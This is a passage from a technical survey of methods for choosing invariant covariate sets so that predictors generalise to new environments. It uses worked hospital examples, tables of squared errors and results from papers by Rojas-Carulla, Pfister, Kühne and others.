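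The fourth test, on molecules, is harder to interpret. The model had the best accuracy on all four laboratory assays. On one of them its accuracy was 0.866, against 0.728 for the runner-up, but that figure was the same to three decimals in every repetition, as it would be if the model always predicted the more common class. If that class makes up 86.6 per cent of the test molecules, assigning every molecule a 13.4 per cent chance of being in the other class would give a mean squared error of 0.116, slightly better than the model's 0.120.

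The random-intercept model also assumes that γ_e is unrelated to the covariates. This assumption fails in the running model, where X2 is higher in hospitals with a larger c. Suppose c varies across hospitals with mean 0 and variance 4, independently of m. With many patients per hospital, the random-intercept model learns the relationship within each hospital and predicts (X1 + X2)/2 in a new one, with an average error of 1.5. A pooled regression on many such hospitals puts a weight of 5/6 on X2 and 1/6 on X1, because X2 carries some information about c, and its average error is 0.83. Their first simulation breaks the same assumption, since the environment also shifts the covariates there, yet the random-intercept model still did well. Which approach predicts better therefore depends on how much information the covariates carry about the hospital's effect on Y, and on whether there are enough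 training hospitals for a pooled regression to learn it.

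## When several sets are invariant in training, which one should be used?

Several sets often pass the invariance test in the training hospitals, and choosing one means making an assumption about what will change in the new hospital. This is clearer in World A if we add two covariates from earlier, the fluids X5 := v + N5 and the blood marker X4 := Y − X5 + N4. Let one training hospital have m = v = 0 and the other m = 2 and v = 1, with d = 0 in both.

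Six of the 16 subsets are then invariant in training: {X1}, {X1, X5}, {X1, X4, X5}, and each of these with X2 added. All six contain X1 because m differs between the hospitals. X4 appears only with X5 because the marker is misleading unless one knows how much fluid the patient received.

The parents of Y are {X1}. The Markov blanket is the smallest set that, once known, leaves no other covariate able to help predict Y within one environment. It consists of the parents of Y, the children of Y, and the other parents of those children, so here it is all four covariates. If prescribing can change, the stable blanket leaves out X2, so it is {X1, X4, X5}, as before. Pfister and colleagues show that the stable blanket always contains the parents and is contained in the Markov blanket. It equals the Markov blanket when no covariate is intervened on, and the parents when every covariate is.

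The table gives the squared error of each rule in new hospitals with different values of d, assuming unlimited training data.

| Rule | Covariates used | d = 0 | d = 2 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection of the accepted sets | X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parents, from a known graph | X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Most predictive accepted set | X1, X2, X4, X5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 3.11 |
| Equal average over all six accepted sets | X1, X2, X4, X5 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 1.71 |
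| Stable blanket, from a known graph and known targets | X1, X4, X5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The most predictive accepted set is better than the stable blanket only when d is between about −1.2 and 1.2. But to choose the stable blanket, the modeller has to know that prescribing can change, which these training data do not show. With a third training hospital at d = 2, the most predictive accepted set would be the stable blanket.

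### The most predictive accepted set

The search by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues works as follows:

1. For every subset S, fit a linear regression of Y on X_S to part of the pooled training data (40 per cent in their experiments).
2. Compute the residuals on the rest of the data, and test whether they have the same distribution in every environment.
3. If the p-value is above a threshold δ, accept S and record its squared error on the held-out data.
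4. Return the accepted set with the smallest error.

The threshold δ sets how much accuracy the modeller gives up for invariance. When δ = 0, every set passes and the method becomes a pooled regression on all covariates. When δ is near 1, no set passes, so the method needs a fallback, such as the set with the largest p-value.

The choice of test also matters. For normally distributed data, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest comparing only the variances of the residuals, reasoning that an intercept makes their means zero. However, the intercept of a pooled regression makes only the overall mean zero. If hospitals differ by constant shifts in m, v and d, each subset's residuals have the same variance in every hospital, so this test would accept every subset. Their other test, which uses kernels to check whether the residuals are independent of the environment label, can also detect differences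 in means.

In simulations with six covariates, three of them causes of Y, the search predicted about as well as a regression on the true causes when there were more than five training environments. The search took 0.07 seconds for six covariates and 1.6 seconds for ten. The simulations with 30 covariates used a greedy search that adds or removes one covariate at a time, which has no theoretical guarantee.

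Rojas-Carulla and colleagues say that using prediction error to pick among accepted sets is a design choice. For cautious applications, they suggest reporting the predictions of all accepted sets, or the union of their prediction intervals. In the original running model, a patient with X1 = 0 and X2 = 3 has a predicted harm of 0 from {X1} and 1.5 from {X1, X2}. The 95 per cent intervals are −1.96 to 1.96 and 0.11 to 2.89, so their union runs from −1.96 to 2.89. This union covers at least 95 per cent of patients in a new hospital if at least one of the two sets stays invariant there.

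### Averaging over accepted sets

Invariance tests can be wrong, and if only one set is used, a single wrong result can produce a bad predictor. *Stabilised regression*, the method of Pfister and colleagues, fits a regression for each subset of covariates and averages, with equal weights, those whose subsets pass the invariance test and predict nearly as well as the best subset that passes. The cutoff for "nearly as well" is based on how much the best subset's error varies when the data are resampled many times.

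This protects against sampling error but not against a shift that did not occur in training. With enough data from the original running model, the accuracy cutoff excludes {X1}, and the method returns (X1 + X2)/2. Without the cutoff, the average over {X1} and {X1, X2} would be 3/4·X1 + 1/4·X2, which happens to be the best compromise between worlds A and B when d² = 4.

Pfister and colleagues tested stabilised regression on 1,000 random linear models with ten covariates, four of which were intervened on. The shifts were at most 1 in training and at most 10 in testing. In 542 of the models the stable blanket equalled the Markov blanket, and most methods did about equally well. In the other 458, stabilised regression had a lower error than an instrumental-variable regression, which aims for the same set but has a higher variance. Anchor regression did not generalise, because the test shifts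 were much larger than those in training. Every covariate that shifted in testing had also shifted in training, so these simulations do not cover a case like d = 0 in both hospitals.

Strong shifts in training also help an ordinary pooled regression. Pfister and colleagues prove that, in linear models, its weights on covariates outside the stable blanket shrink to zero as the training shifts grow. In their version of the running model, where only X2 shifts, the pooled weight on X2 is 1/(2 + V), where V is the variance of the shift across environments. This weight falls from 1/2 without shifts to 1/12 when V = 10. Selecting invariant sets therefore helps most when the training shifts are weaker than the shifts in new environments.

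### Worst-case and average error

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (Theorem 1) prove a worst-case guarantee for the predictor based on S* over the environments that satisfy (A1'). Roughly, each such environment has a counterpart with the same X_S* in which the remaining covariates are pure noise. No predictor can beat the one based on S* in the counterpart, and the S* predictor has the same error in both environments, so no other predictor can have a lower worst-case error.

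The theorem does not help choose between accepted sets, because each set's predictor is optimal for a different collection of environments. In world A, the collection for {X1} includes every value of d, while the collection for {X1, X2} includes only environments with d = 0, because any other value changes the distribution of Y given both covariates. Kühne and colleagues, who extend the theorem to classification, add that a collection can include shifts that will never occur, and guarding against them makes the predictor less accurate.

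A modeller who will use one predictor in many hospitals may care more about the average error. Proposition 2 of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues compares the invariant predictor with the pooled one in a linear model where the strength of an effect varies. In the running model, this means X2 := γY + N2, with a different γ drawn at random for each hospital and nothing else changing. If γ has mean 0, the pooled predictor's average error over new hospitals is at least that of the predictor X1. For m = 0, the average error of a·X1 + b·X2 is

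(1 − a)² + 1 + b²(1 + 2Σ²),

where Σ² is the variance of γ. This is smallest at a = 1 and b = 0, whichever hospitals were in the training data.

If γ has another mean, the result holds for given training hospitals only once Σ² is large enough. Suppose γ has mean 1 and, by chance, equals 1 in every training hospital. The pooled predictor is then (X1 + X2)/2, and its average error in new hospitals is 0.5 + Σ²/2, which exceeds 1 when Σ² > 1. But with many training hospitals that represent the whole population, the pooled regression approaches the linear predictor with the lowest average error. For Σ² = 1, that predictor is 3/4·X1 + 1/4·X2, with an average error of 0.75. The argument that the invariant set gives lower average error therefore depends on the training hospitals being few or unrepresentative.

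### When the causes give the best worst case

The causal function f is a minimax solution if some intervention removes the confounding, as mentioned earlier. Christiansen and colleagues prove this (Proposition 3.1) by splitting up the error of a predictor h. If ξ is the part of Y that f does not explain, the error is

E[(f(X) − h(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2·E[ξ·(f(X) − h(X))].

Interventions on the covariates do not change E[ξ²], so f has the same error in every environment. If at least one intervention makes the covariates independent of ξ, the last term is zero in that environment, and no predictor can have an error below E[ξ²] there. In world A, ξ is NY, which also affects X2 because X2 is an effect of Y. If some hospital might prescribe at random, predicting from X1 therefore gives the lowest worst-case error. The same conclusion holds for linear predictors when the shifts are unbounded in every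 direction.

When the shifts are bounded, a predictor that uses some effects can do better than the causal function, as 5/6·X1 + 1/6·X2 did in world A for d² up to 4. If the real shifts are a subset of those the modeller planned for, Proposition 3.4 guarantees that the predictor with the lowest worst-case error does no worse than the causal function. Larger shifts can remove this advantage. In world A, the predictor's error is 0.72 + d²/36, which exceeds the causal function's error of 1 when |d| is above about 3.2 and reaches 3.5 at d = 10.

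### Guarantees for the stable blanket

Lemma 2 of Kühne and colleagues states that, in each allowed environment, the stable-blanket predictor has the lowest error among predictors that do not use the forbidden covariates, which are the intervened children of Y and everything downstream of them. The stable blanket contains all the information the remaining covariates carry about Y, and its relationship with Y does not change. The parents of Y are never forbidden, so the stable-blanket predictor never has higher error than a predictor that uses only the parents. The lemma assumes no hidden variables, no intervention on Y and a known graph, though the new environment may add arrows within the limits described earlier.

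Whether a predictor that does use forbidden covariates could have a lower worst-case error is a harder question. Theorem 5 says it cannot if, for every environment e, there is an environment e′ with these properties:

- The covariates in the stable blanket have the same distribution in e′ as in e.
- In e′, the forbidden covariates give no information about Y beyond what the other covariates give.

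The stable-blanket predictor has the same error in both environments, and no predictor beats it in e′. Kühne and colleagues also give a version based on the graph. It requires that every child of Y downstream of an intervened child is also intervened on, and that for every environment there is another that replaces all the intervened children with independent noise. In world A with d² at most 4, the stable blanket {X1} has an error of 1 and is not worst-case optimal, because no allowed environment replaces X2 with independent noise.

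Example 7 of Kühne and colleagues shows why strong interventions are not enough without the condition on the graph. In a hospital version, half the patients are infected, and doctors prescribe antibiotics partly in response to infection, in ways that vary by hospital. A blood culture detects infection perfectly in untreated patients but is wrong for 10 per cent of those taking antibiotics. The culture is downstream of the antibiotics, so it is forbidden. The stable blanket is empty, so a model that uses it predicts a 50 per cent risk for everyone, with a mean squared error of 0.25. A model that uses the culture, predicting a risk of 100 or 0 per cent for untreated patients and 90 or 10 per cent for treated ones, has an error of at most 0.09 in every hospital.

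This predictor uses the accuracy of the culture, which is stable, and ignores what the prescription reveals about the infection. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) studies predictors of this type in general. It splits the covariates into *stable* ones, whose mechanisms never change, and *mutable* ones, whose mechanisms may. It then predicts Y from the stable covariates, treating the mutable ones as if an intervention had set them to their observed values.

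Liu and colleagues prove that using every stable covariate in this way is best when essentially the same condition on the graph holds. Otherwise it can be worse than using none. Kühne and colleagues give a numerical example with the same graph as the blood culture example. Suppose a patient's condition Y is equally likely to worsen (−1), stay the same (0) or improve (1). Doctors may order a scan, which shows whether the patient has got worse. If they order no scan, the record contains a random entry. The predictor that uses the scan result predicts −1 if the scan shows a worse condition, 0.5 if it does not, and 0 if there was no scan.

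| Who gets a scan | Predictor based on the scan | Always predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training: 3/4 of changed patients, 1/4 of unchanged ones | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| New hospital: only unchanged patients | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| New hospital: nobody | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Choosing the stable predictor with the lowest training error would mean using the one based on the scan, which has the higher worst-case error. The blood culture and the scan have the same graph, but the extra information lowers the worst-case error for the blood culture and raises it for the scan, so the graph alone is not enough to decide which predictor to use.

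Liu and colleagues propose to estimate the worst case directly:

1. Learn from the training environments which mechanisms change, and the part of the causal graph needed to check the condition.
2. If the condition holds, use all the stable covariates.
3. Otherwise, for each subset of them, train a neural network that sets the mutable covariates as a function of their parents so as to make the predictor's error as large as possible.
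4. Choose the subset with the smallest maximum error.

They prove that the largest error in step 3 equals the true worst case when the mutable mechanisms can change in any way. To save computing time, the method evaluates only one subset from each group of subsets that must have the same worst-case error. It assumes that every mechanism that can change does change between at least two training environments. If d = 0 in both training hospitals, the method would classify X2 as stable and have the same problem as the most predictive accepted set.

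### When people respond to the predictor

Sometimes the choice of covariates affects which environment arises. Kühne and colleagues study a game in which a modeller publishes a predictor and other people then intervene on covariates to suit their own aims. They prove that the stable blanket still does at least as well as the parents when those people want to maximise the modeller's error. The same holds when they want a high (or low) prediction and face a penalty for changing the covariates that does not depend on the predictor.

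When the others have different aims, the parents can give a lower error than the stable blanket. In one of the paper's examples, there are two possible environments, and the others choose the one with the lower average squared prediction. The parent-based predictor has errors of 0.25 in the first environment and 0.22 in the second, and the stable-blanket predictor has errors of 0.25 and 0. The others choose the second environment if the modeller uses the parents and the first if the modeller uses the stable blanket, so the modeller's error is 0.22 with the parents and 0.25 with the stable blanket.

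US credit scoring shows that dropping a covariate can make predictions less accurate for some people. For a fee, some companies add an applicant to a stranger's well-kept credit card account, which improves the applicant's record but not their ability to repay. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that one such account moves 28 per cent of subprime borrowers into a better credit segment. Leaving these accounts out of the model did not measurably change its overall accuracy, but it reduced accuracy for applicants with at most two accounts of their own. FICO, the score's developer, announced that it would exclude these accounts, but reduced their weight instead after warnings that excluding them might break lending rules.

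### When every covariate is an effect of the response

In many prediction problems, none of the target's causes are recorded, as when a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms. The parent set is then empty, so the parent-based predictor is a constant. In one example, the disease is Y := NY, antibiotics are X2 := Y + d + N2, and a marker that nobody intervenes on is X4 := Y + N4. Predicting 0 gives an error of 1, while predicting X4/2 from the stable blanket {X4} gives an error of 0.5. If d varies in training, the accepted sets are the empty set and {X4}, so their intersection is also empty.

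If X2 is the only covariate, the stable blanket is also empty. When d² can be at most D, the predictor with the lowest worst-case error is X2/(2 + D). Its worst-case error is (1 + D)/(2 + D), which is 0.67 for D = 1 and 0.92 for D = 10. Giving the effect a small weight is therefore better than ignoring it for any finite D, but the gain shrinks to zero as D grows.

The assumption that there are no interventions on Y is strong here. Since Y has no recorded causes, its distribution must be the same in every hospital, so a disease would have to be equally common everywhere. If the mean of Y moves from 0 to 2, the error of the constant prediction rises from 1 to 5, and the error of X4/2 rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

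### Hidden variables and cycles

With a hidden confounder, even the recorded parents may not be invariant. Suppose that a longer delay before admission makes an infection more severe, severity affects organ damage, and organ damage affects harm. Frailty, which nobody records, also makes the infection more severe and directly affects harm. Hospitals differ only in the delay, and organ damage is the only recorded parent of harm. Because delay and frailty both increase severity, which affects organ damage, patients with a short delay are more likely to be frail than others with the same organ damage. The set {organ damage} is therefore not invariant, but adding the delay makes it invariant.

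*Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) extends the stable blanket to graphs with hidden variables. Conditioning on the Markov blanket can open paths between the environment and Y. On each of these paths, the modeller picks a covariate where two arrows meet, then drops that covariate and all its descendants. The Markov blanket of Y among the remaining covariates is a *stable frontier*, which Xiang proves is invariant. Different picks can lead to different frontiers, so there may be no single stable blanket.

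Kühne and colleagues give an example with a symptom A := a·Y + noise, a dose B that varies by hospital, and a blood level C := B + noise. Hidden causes link A with B, and C with Y. All noise terms have variance 1, and the noise terms of each linked pair have a correlation of 0.5. Both {A} and {B, C} are frontiers, but their union is not invariant and their intersection is empty. The error is 1/(1 + a²) with {A} and 0.75 with {B, C}, so {A} is better when a = 2 and worse when a = 1/2, although the graph is the same. A predictor that uses A and the difference C − B has a lower error than either set. Its error is 0.19 when a = 2 and 0.63 when a = 1/2, however hospitals set the dose. Choosing among subsets of covariates can therefore miss the best invariant predictor.

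Kühne and colleagues extend Lemma 2 to a fixed frontier. If the parents are invariant, which is no longer guaranteed, the frontier is at least as good as the parents in every environment. The researchers use the construction to explain which sensors stay reliable in a light tunnel experiment.

Xiang also covers causal cycles, such as when price and supply affect each other, or when doctors adjust a dose based on blood pressure, which the dose also changes. The variables in one feedback loop form a single block, and a modified version of d-separation applies to the blocks. If there are no hidden variables, there is again a unique smallest set that is both informative about Y and invariant under the interventions. When cycles and hidden variables occur together, the result holds only under additional conditions.

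## What can be checked before deployment?

Every rule for choosing an invariant set assumes something about what will change in the new hospital. A modeller can test part of that assumption before deployment. How much they can test depends on whether they have only data from the training hospitals or also have unlabelled patient records from the new hospital, a few labelled ones, or knowledge of how that hospital works.

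### Holding out a training environment

With training data only, the modeller can treat each training hospital in turn as if it were new:

1. Set one hospital aside.
2. Repeat the whole analysis on the others, including the choice of covariates and any tuning.
3. Predict in the held-out hospital, record the squared error, and test whether the residuals there have the same distribution as in the other hospitals.

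Step 2 matters because a covariate set chosen using data from the held-out hospital has already passed a test there. An invariance method therefore needs at least three training hospitals, so that two are left to compare after one is held out.

In the running model, a modeller can still fix the covariates and check each set by fitting in one hospital and predicting in the other.

| Covariates used | Error in the hospital used for fitting | Error in the held-out hospital |
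|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The check identifies the two sets that are not invariant in training. It also ranks {X1, X2} first, although in world A that set has an error of 1.5 in a hospital with d = 2. Both training hospitals have d = 0, so neither can represent a hospital that prescribes differently. Held-out results are informative about the new hospital only if it differs from the training hospitals in the same way that they differ from each other.

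### Environments as draws from a population

Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) make this condition precise in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, which extends a 2011 conference paper. They assume that every environment, including the new one, is an independent draw from a single population of environments. Their example is flow cytometry, which measures the properties of individual cells in a blood sample. Each patient is an environment, and an expert must mark the cells of the type that matters for the diagnosis. Patients differ for biological and technical reasons, but almost every cell type tends to score high or low on the same measurements from patient to patient, so the next patient is plausibly another draw from the same population.

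Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, make the same assumption and bound the gap between the training error and the average error over the population. Part of this bound shrinks only as the number of environments grows, no matter how many cases each environment contains. Their method also needs the relationship between Y and the covariates to be stable or to vary smoothly, which they say is not true in many applications.

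Under this assumption, a simple argument about ranks limits how often the new hospital can be a bad surprise. Suppose the modeller fits a predictor in some hospitals and measures its error in k others. Independent draws from one population are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them does not change the probability of any outcome. Each of the k + 1 errors, the k measured ones and the future one, is therefore equally likely to be the largest, so

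P(error in the new hospital exceeds all k others) ≤ 1/(k + 1).

If a new hospital is exchangeable with the n held-out hospitals, the chance that a predictor trained without any of them does worse there than at every held-out hospital is at most 1/(n + 1). That is 20 per cent with four held-out hospitals and 5 per cent with 19. Under that assumption, the bound holds for any type of predictor and any kind of shift between hospitals.

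The bound limits how often the new error exceeds the others, but not by how much. It is also an average over all the hospitals that could have been drawn, including the held-out ones. In the population where one hospital in ten has d = 2 and the rest have d = 0, the chance that four held-out hospitals have d = 0 and the new one has d = 2 is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6 per cent, well within the bound. But once the modeller has seen four hospitals with d = 0, the chance that the next one has d = 2 is still 10 per cent. The bound also applies only to the predictor that the modeller tested. If the modeller then refits it on all the hospitals, as is common, the bound does not cover the new version.

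Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, avoid relying on one arbitrary split. They fit the model on every possible choice of r environments out of n, measure its error in each remaining environment, and pool all these errors. If T is the value below which a share τ of the pooled errors lies, then

P(error in the new environment ≤ T) ≥ τ · (n − r)/(n + 1).

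The fraction is the probability that r + 1 environments, drawn at random from the n old ones and the new one, are all old. Ordinary leave-one-out validation has r = n − 1, so with 20 hospitals the guaranteed probability is less than 5 per cent. Fitting on few environments gives a much stronger guarantee, but for a predictor trained on less data. The formula also holds for quantities other than the error, such as the average residual in the new hospital, so an analyst can use it to forecast how far invariance will fail.

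Andrews and colleagues applied the method to 44 groups of people who had stated the sure amount of money they valued as much as a gamble. When they trained and tested within one group, random forests predicted slightly better than economic models of risk in most groups. When they tested on new groups, the economic models predicted better. They divided each model's error on a new group by the lowest error that any of their methods achieved when fitted to that group. The 81 per cent forecast interval for this ratio was 1.02 to 2.62 for the leading economic model and 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. For groups that had seen the same gambles, the intervals were almost identical, so new covariate values seem to be the main reason the flexible methods predicted worse.

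### When the population assumption is implausible

The assumption that environments are exchangeable fails if someone chose the training environments for a reason related to the result. Andrews and colleagues cite energy-saving experiments whose first sites had characteristics associated with larger effects. They also think data from before and after a policy change are unlikely to be exchangeable. The same concern applies to a hospital that has just changed its prescribing rules.

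The answer also depends on whether an environment is a group or a study. Of the 44 groups, 30 came from a single study. If environments are groups, the next one may come from a study already in the data, but if they are studies, the next one is a new study. The results were similar under both definitions.

An analyst who doubts the assumption can weaken it by supposing that the new environment comes from a different population, in which any kind of environment is at most Γ times more or less likely than in the old one. Reweighting the errors then gives a guarantee of τ·(n − r)/(n + Γ²). For the 44 groups with r = 1 and τ = 0.95, the guarantee falls from 91 per cent at Γ = 1 to 77 per cent at Γ = 3. The limit T also rises if the analyst does not know the weights and must assume the least favourable ones. The guarantee does not cover a hospital of a kind that never occurs in the training population,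 whatever the value of Γ.

### Quantile risk minimisation

The population assumption also gives a training objective between the average and the worst case. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, look for the predictor f with the smallest t such that

P(error of f in a random environment ≤ t) ≥ α.

The objective is the median error across environments at α = 0.5, and the worst-case error at α = 1, ignoring environments of probability zero. In the population where one hospital in ten has d = 2, world A gives the following results for predictors of the form (1−b)·X1 + b·X2.

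| Objective | b | Error when d = 0 | Error when d = 2 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average | 0.42 | 0.51 | 1.21 | 0.58 |
| Quantile, α = 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Quantile, α = 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

At α = 0.9, the objective ignores the hospitals with d = 2, while at α = 0.95 they determine the predictor. The modeller therefore has to decide how rare a type of hospital must be before its patients no longer affect the predictor.

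In practice, the modeller must estimate the distribution of errors from the training environments. Eastwood and colleagues do this with a smooth curve that extends beyond the largest training error. As α approaches 1, the method increasingly favours predictors with the same error everywhere. When they tested it on the three equations of the running model, using 1,000 environments with varying spread in X2, the weights approached 1 on X1 and 0 on X2. They prove that the method finds the causal weights in linear models if no other predictor has the same error in every training environment and an error at least as low as the causal predictor's. The two original hospitals violate this condition, since (X1 + X2)/2 has an error of 0.5 in both.

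With few environments, α only roughly controls how cautious the predictor is. Eastwood and colleagues had 243 training environments in a test on wildlife photographs, each environment being one automatic camera. On 48 new cameras, the 90th percentile of the loss was 1.81 after training with α = 0.9, compared with 2.73 for the pooled predictor. The average loss was 0.98, compared with 1.31. They caution that the test cameras may not come from the same population as the training cameras.

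Eastwood and colleagues also describe how to make the assumption hold by design. One could pick 100 US hospitals at random, collect and label their data, train with the desired α, and deploy to all US hospitals. Random selection ensures that the hospitals outside the sample resemble those in it, but it doesn't help with hospitals that open or change their practice after the data are collected. They concede that without such a design, independent draws are rare, because hospitals share funders and suppliers.

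### Unlabelled patients from the new hospital

Covariates usually arrive before outcomes, so a modeller can check before deployment whether X2 still relates to X1 as it did in training. In both training hospitals of the running model, the gap X2 − X1 has mean 0 and variance 2. If the new hospital has d = 2, the mean gap there is 2. With 50 patients its standard error is 0.2, so the modeller will notice the change. A hospital with sicker patients (m = 5) also has a higher average X2, but X1 rises by the same amount and the mean gap stays at 0.

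It does not determine what the modeller should do about the shift. The three cases below produce identical distributions of X1 and X2 and the same average gap of 2.

| What changed in the new hospital | Error with X1 | Error with (X1 + X2)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| World A, freer prescribing (d = 2) | 1 | 1.5 |
| World B, freer prescribing (d = 2) | 2 | 0.5 |
| World A, more harm at the same severity (c = 2) | 5 | 1.5 |

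Dropping X2 in response to the alarm is right only in the top row. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove safety either. In world A, c = 2 and d = −2 cancel in X2, which leaves the gap at 0 and the errors at 5 and 4.5. A new rule for recording Y also raises no alarm, because it changes no covariate.

Magliacane and colleagues use causal inference to get more out of unlabelled data, under their assumptions that independences involving Y persist and that the change of domain, C1, has no direct effect on Y. Their procedure has four steps:

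1. Rank the subsets of covariates by their prediction error in the training domains.
2. Test for conditional independences. Tests that do not involve Y use the data from all domains, and tests that do involve it use the training domains only.
3. Give the results and the assumptions to an automatic theorem prover. Starting from the most accurate subset, ask whether the subset must separate Y from C1.
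4. Use the first subset for which the prover finds a proof. If there is none, make no prediction.

In the original world A, the prover can find the earlier proof that {X1} separates Y from C1, and the unexplained shift in X2 counts against {X1, X2}. The modified versions of worlds A and B are both faithful and give the same results on every test, but the right set differs between them, so a correct procedure has to abstain.

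Magliacane and colleagues simulated 200 linear models with three measured variables, and the procedure gave an answer in 121. Where the shifts were large, its predictions were better than those of the covariate subset that was most accurate in training. Where the new domain was similar to the old ones, its predictions seemed worse, since leaving out a covariate reduces accuracy even when nothing has changed. The implementation could handle about seven variables on a laptop.

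*Scalable Causal Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, Pandey and Jamshidi, 2021) speeds up the search by considering only subsets of the Markov blanket of Y. Its algorithm tests whether Y is independent of the context variables in the training domains and assumes that the result also holds in new domains. With the two original hospitals, it would return {X1, X2}, because m is the only context variable that differs between them. The faster search therefore loses the protection that unlabelled data could have given against a shift in d.

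A predictor can also take unlabelled patients as input. Blanchard and colleagues train a function that takes a patient's covariates and the distribution of covariates in that patient's environment. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places this approach between domain generalisation and domain adaptation, the latter of which uses samples from the new environment during training. Suppose the training hospitals had differed in d. In world A, the best prediction in every hospital is (X1 + X2 − gap)/2, where the gap is that hospital's average of X2 − X1, and its error is 0.5 for every d. In world B, the same training would show that the gap needs no correction. Blanchard and colleagues prove that such a function can match the best predictor in almost every environment if the distribution of the covariates determines the distribution of Y given the covariates. That condition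 fails if the gap comes from d in some hospitals and from c in others.

On the blood-cell problem, Muandet and colleagues held out each of 30 transplant patients in turn. A standard classifier trained on pooled data labelled 92.0 per cent of cells correctly. A classifier that also used each patient's distribution, after a transformation that made the patients' data more alike, labelled 94.8 per cent correctly. The spread between patients fell from 8.2 to 3.8 points.

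### A few labelled patients

Labels from the new hospital make it possible to test invariance there directly. The modeller compares the average residual in the new hospital with zero, its value in training. To detect a bias of δ with 80 per cent probability in a test at the 5 per cent level, the number of patients needed is about

n = 7.85 · σ²/δ²,

where σ² is the residual variance. In world A, the residuals of (X1 + X2)/2 have a variance of 0.5 and a bias of d/2. In world B, the residuals of X1 have a variance of 1 and the same size of bias.

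| Shift d | Patients needed to reject {X1, X2} in world A | Patients needed to reject {X1} in world B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 785 |

Shifts that take hundreds of patients to detect do little damage. At d = 0.2, the bias adds only 0.01 to the squared error. In world A, (X1 + X2)/2 predicts better than X1 until |d| exceeds about 1.4, so a test on a large enough sample can reject a set that the modeller should keep. Comparing the predictors' errors is a better way to choose between them, but the errors are noisier. At d = 2 in world A, the predictor with the lower average error on ten labelled patients is the better one only about 80 per cent of the time, and on thirty patients about 93 per cent.

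Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work out how many labels such a choice requires in linear regression. The answer depends on the *margin*, the difference in error between the best candidate and the others in the new environment. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled cases can require a number of labels proportional to 1/margin². Their procedure needs a number proportional to 1/margin, times the logarithm of the number of candidates:

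1. Fit one regression per candidate set on the training data.
2. Fit a regression on half of the labelled cases from the new environment, using all covariates. Keep only the candidates whose predictions are close to it. If none are, use this regression and ignore the training data.
3. On the other half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average, discard those that are far from it, and repeat until nothing changes.

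Step 2 protects against *negative transfer*, where using the training data makes predictions worse than using the new data alone. Kostin and colleagues also prove that no procedure can do much better. Even with unlimited training data and only two candidates, no method reliably matches the error of the better one if the margin is too small. In linear causal models, larger changes in mechanisms produce larger margins, so the labels are most useful when a wrong choice would do the most harm. The guarantees require enough training data, and the covariates in the new environment must not differ too much from those in training.

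Rojas-Carulla and colleagues use labels for another purpose, to recover the information in covariates outside the invariant set. They treat these covariates as missing for every training patient. In world A with S* = {X1}, the method uses X1 and Y from the training patients, and X1, X2 and Y from the labelled patients at the new hospital. An iterative algorithm fills in the missing values of X2 from the current estimates, re-estimates how all the variables vary together, and repeats. If the model also estimates the means, it can approach (X1 + X2 − 2)/2 at d = 2, with an error of 0.5. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues give no guarantee for this method.

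### Listing what the new hospital could change

A modeller who knows how the data arise may be able to rule out changes that no training data can. In the version of world A with fluids (X5) and a blood marker (X4), the modeller can check whether the new hospital might admit different patients or give fluids by another protocol, and whether it follows the same prescribing rules, uses the same laboratory equipment for the marker, and defines and records harm in the same way. A change in the patient mix or fluid protocol would not affect the invariance of any set below, so the other three answers determine the largest set that stays invariant.

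| Mechanisms that could change, besides those of X1 and X5 | Largest invariant set | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | X1, X2, X4, X5 | 0.33 |
| Prescribing (X2) | X1, X4, X5 | 0.5 |
| The marker (X4) | X1, X2, X5 | 0.5 |
| Both X2 and X4 | X1, X5 | 1 |
| Harm (Y) | None | – |

Kostin and colleagues (2026) use such a list to build candidate covariate sets to compare on the labelled data. For every causal graph and every combination of changes that the modeller cannot rule out, they include the largest sets that d-separate Y from the change. The best candidate predicts at least as well in the new environment as any set that is truly invariant there. In their example, a skin cancer model must work for patients with a different range of skin tones. The modeller knows that one symptom depends on skin tone and isn't sure about another, so the candidates are the causes alone and the causes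 plus the uncertain symptom.

A modeller who is unsure about both prescribing and the marker has four candidate sets. A phone call to the hospital's laboratory can settle one of the two questions and leave two candidates. This can halve the number of labels needed, which depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. Without any labels, the cautious choice is the set in the row where everything doubtful changes, {X1, X5}. Such a list would have marked the antibiotic order, a covariate in Epic's sepsis model, as doubtful.

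## How have invariant predictors done on real data?

When researchers intervene in a system, they know which mechanisms they changed, so they can check whether an invariant predictor works when its conditions hold. With hospital records or census data, nobody knows for certain which mechanisms changed, so a bad result could mean that the method is poor or that its conditions failed.

### Deleting genes in yeast

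Rojas-Carulla and colleagues tested their subset search on data about the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. The data contain 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 samples in which biologists had deleted one known gene. The ordinary samples form one training environment, and all the deletion samples together form the other. The response Y is the activity of one gene, and the covariates are the activities of the others. Each test had three steps:

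1. Select the ten genes that best predict Y, using the Lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero.
2. Take one of the ten that biologists had deleted in some sample, and set that sample aside.
3. Run the subset search on all the remaining data, and predict Y in the sample set aside.

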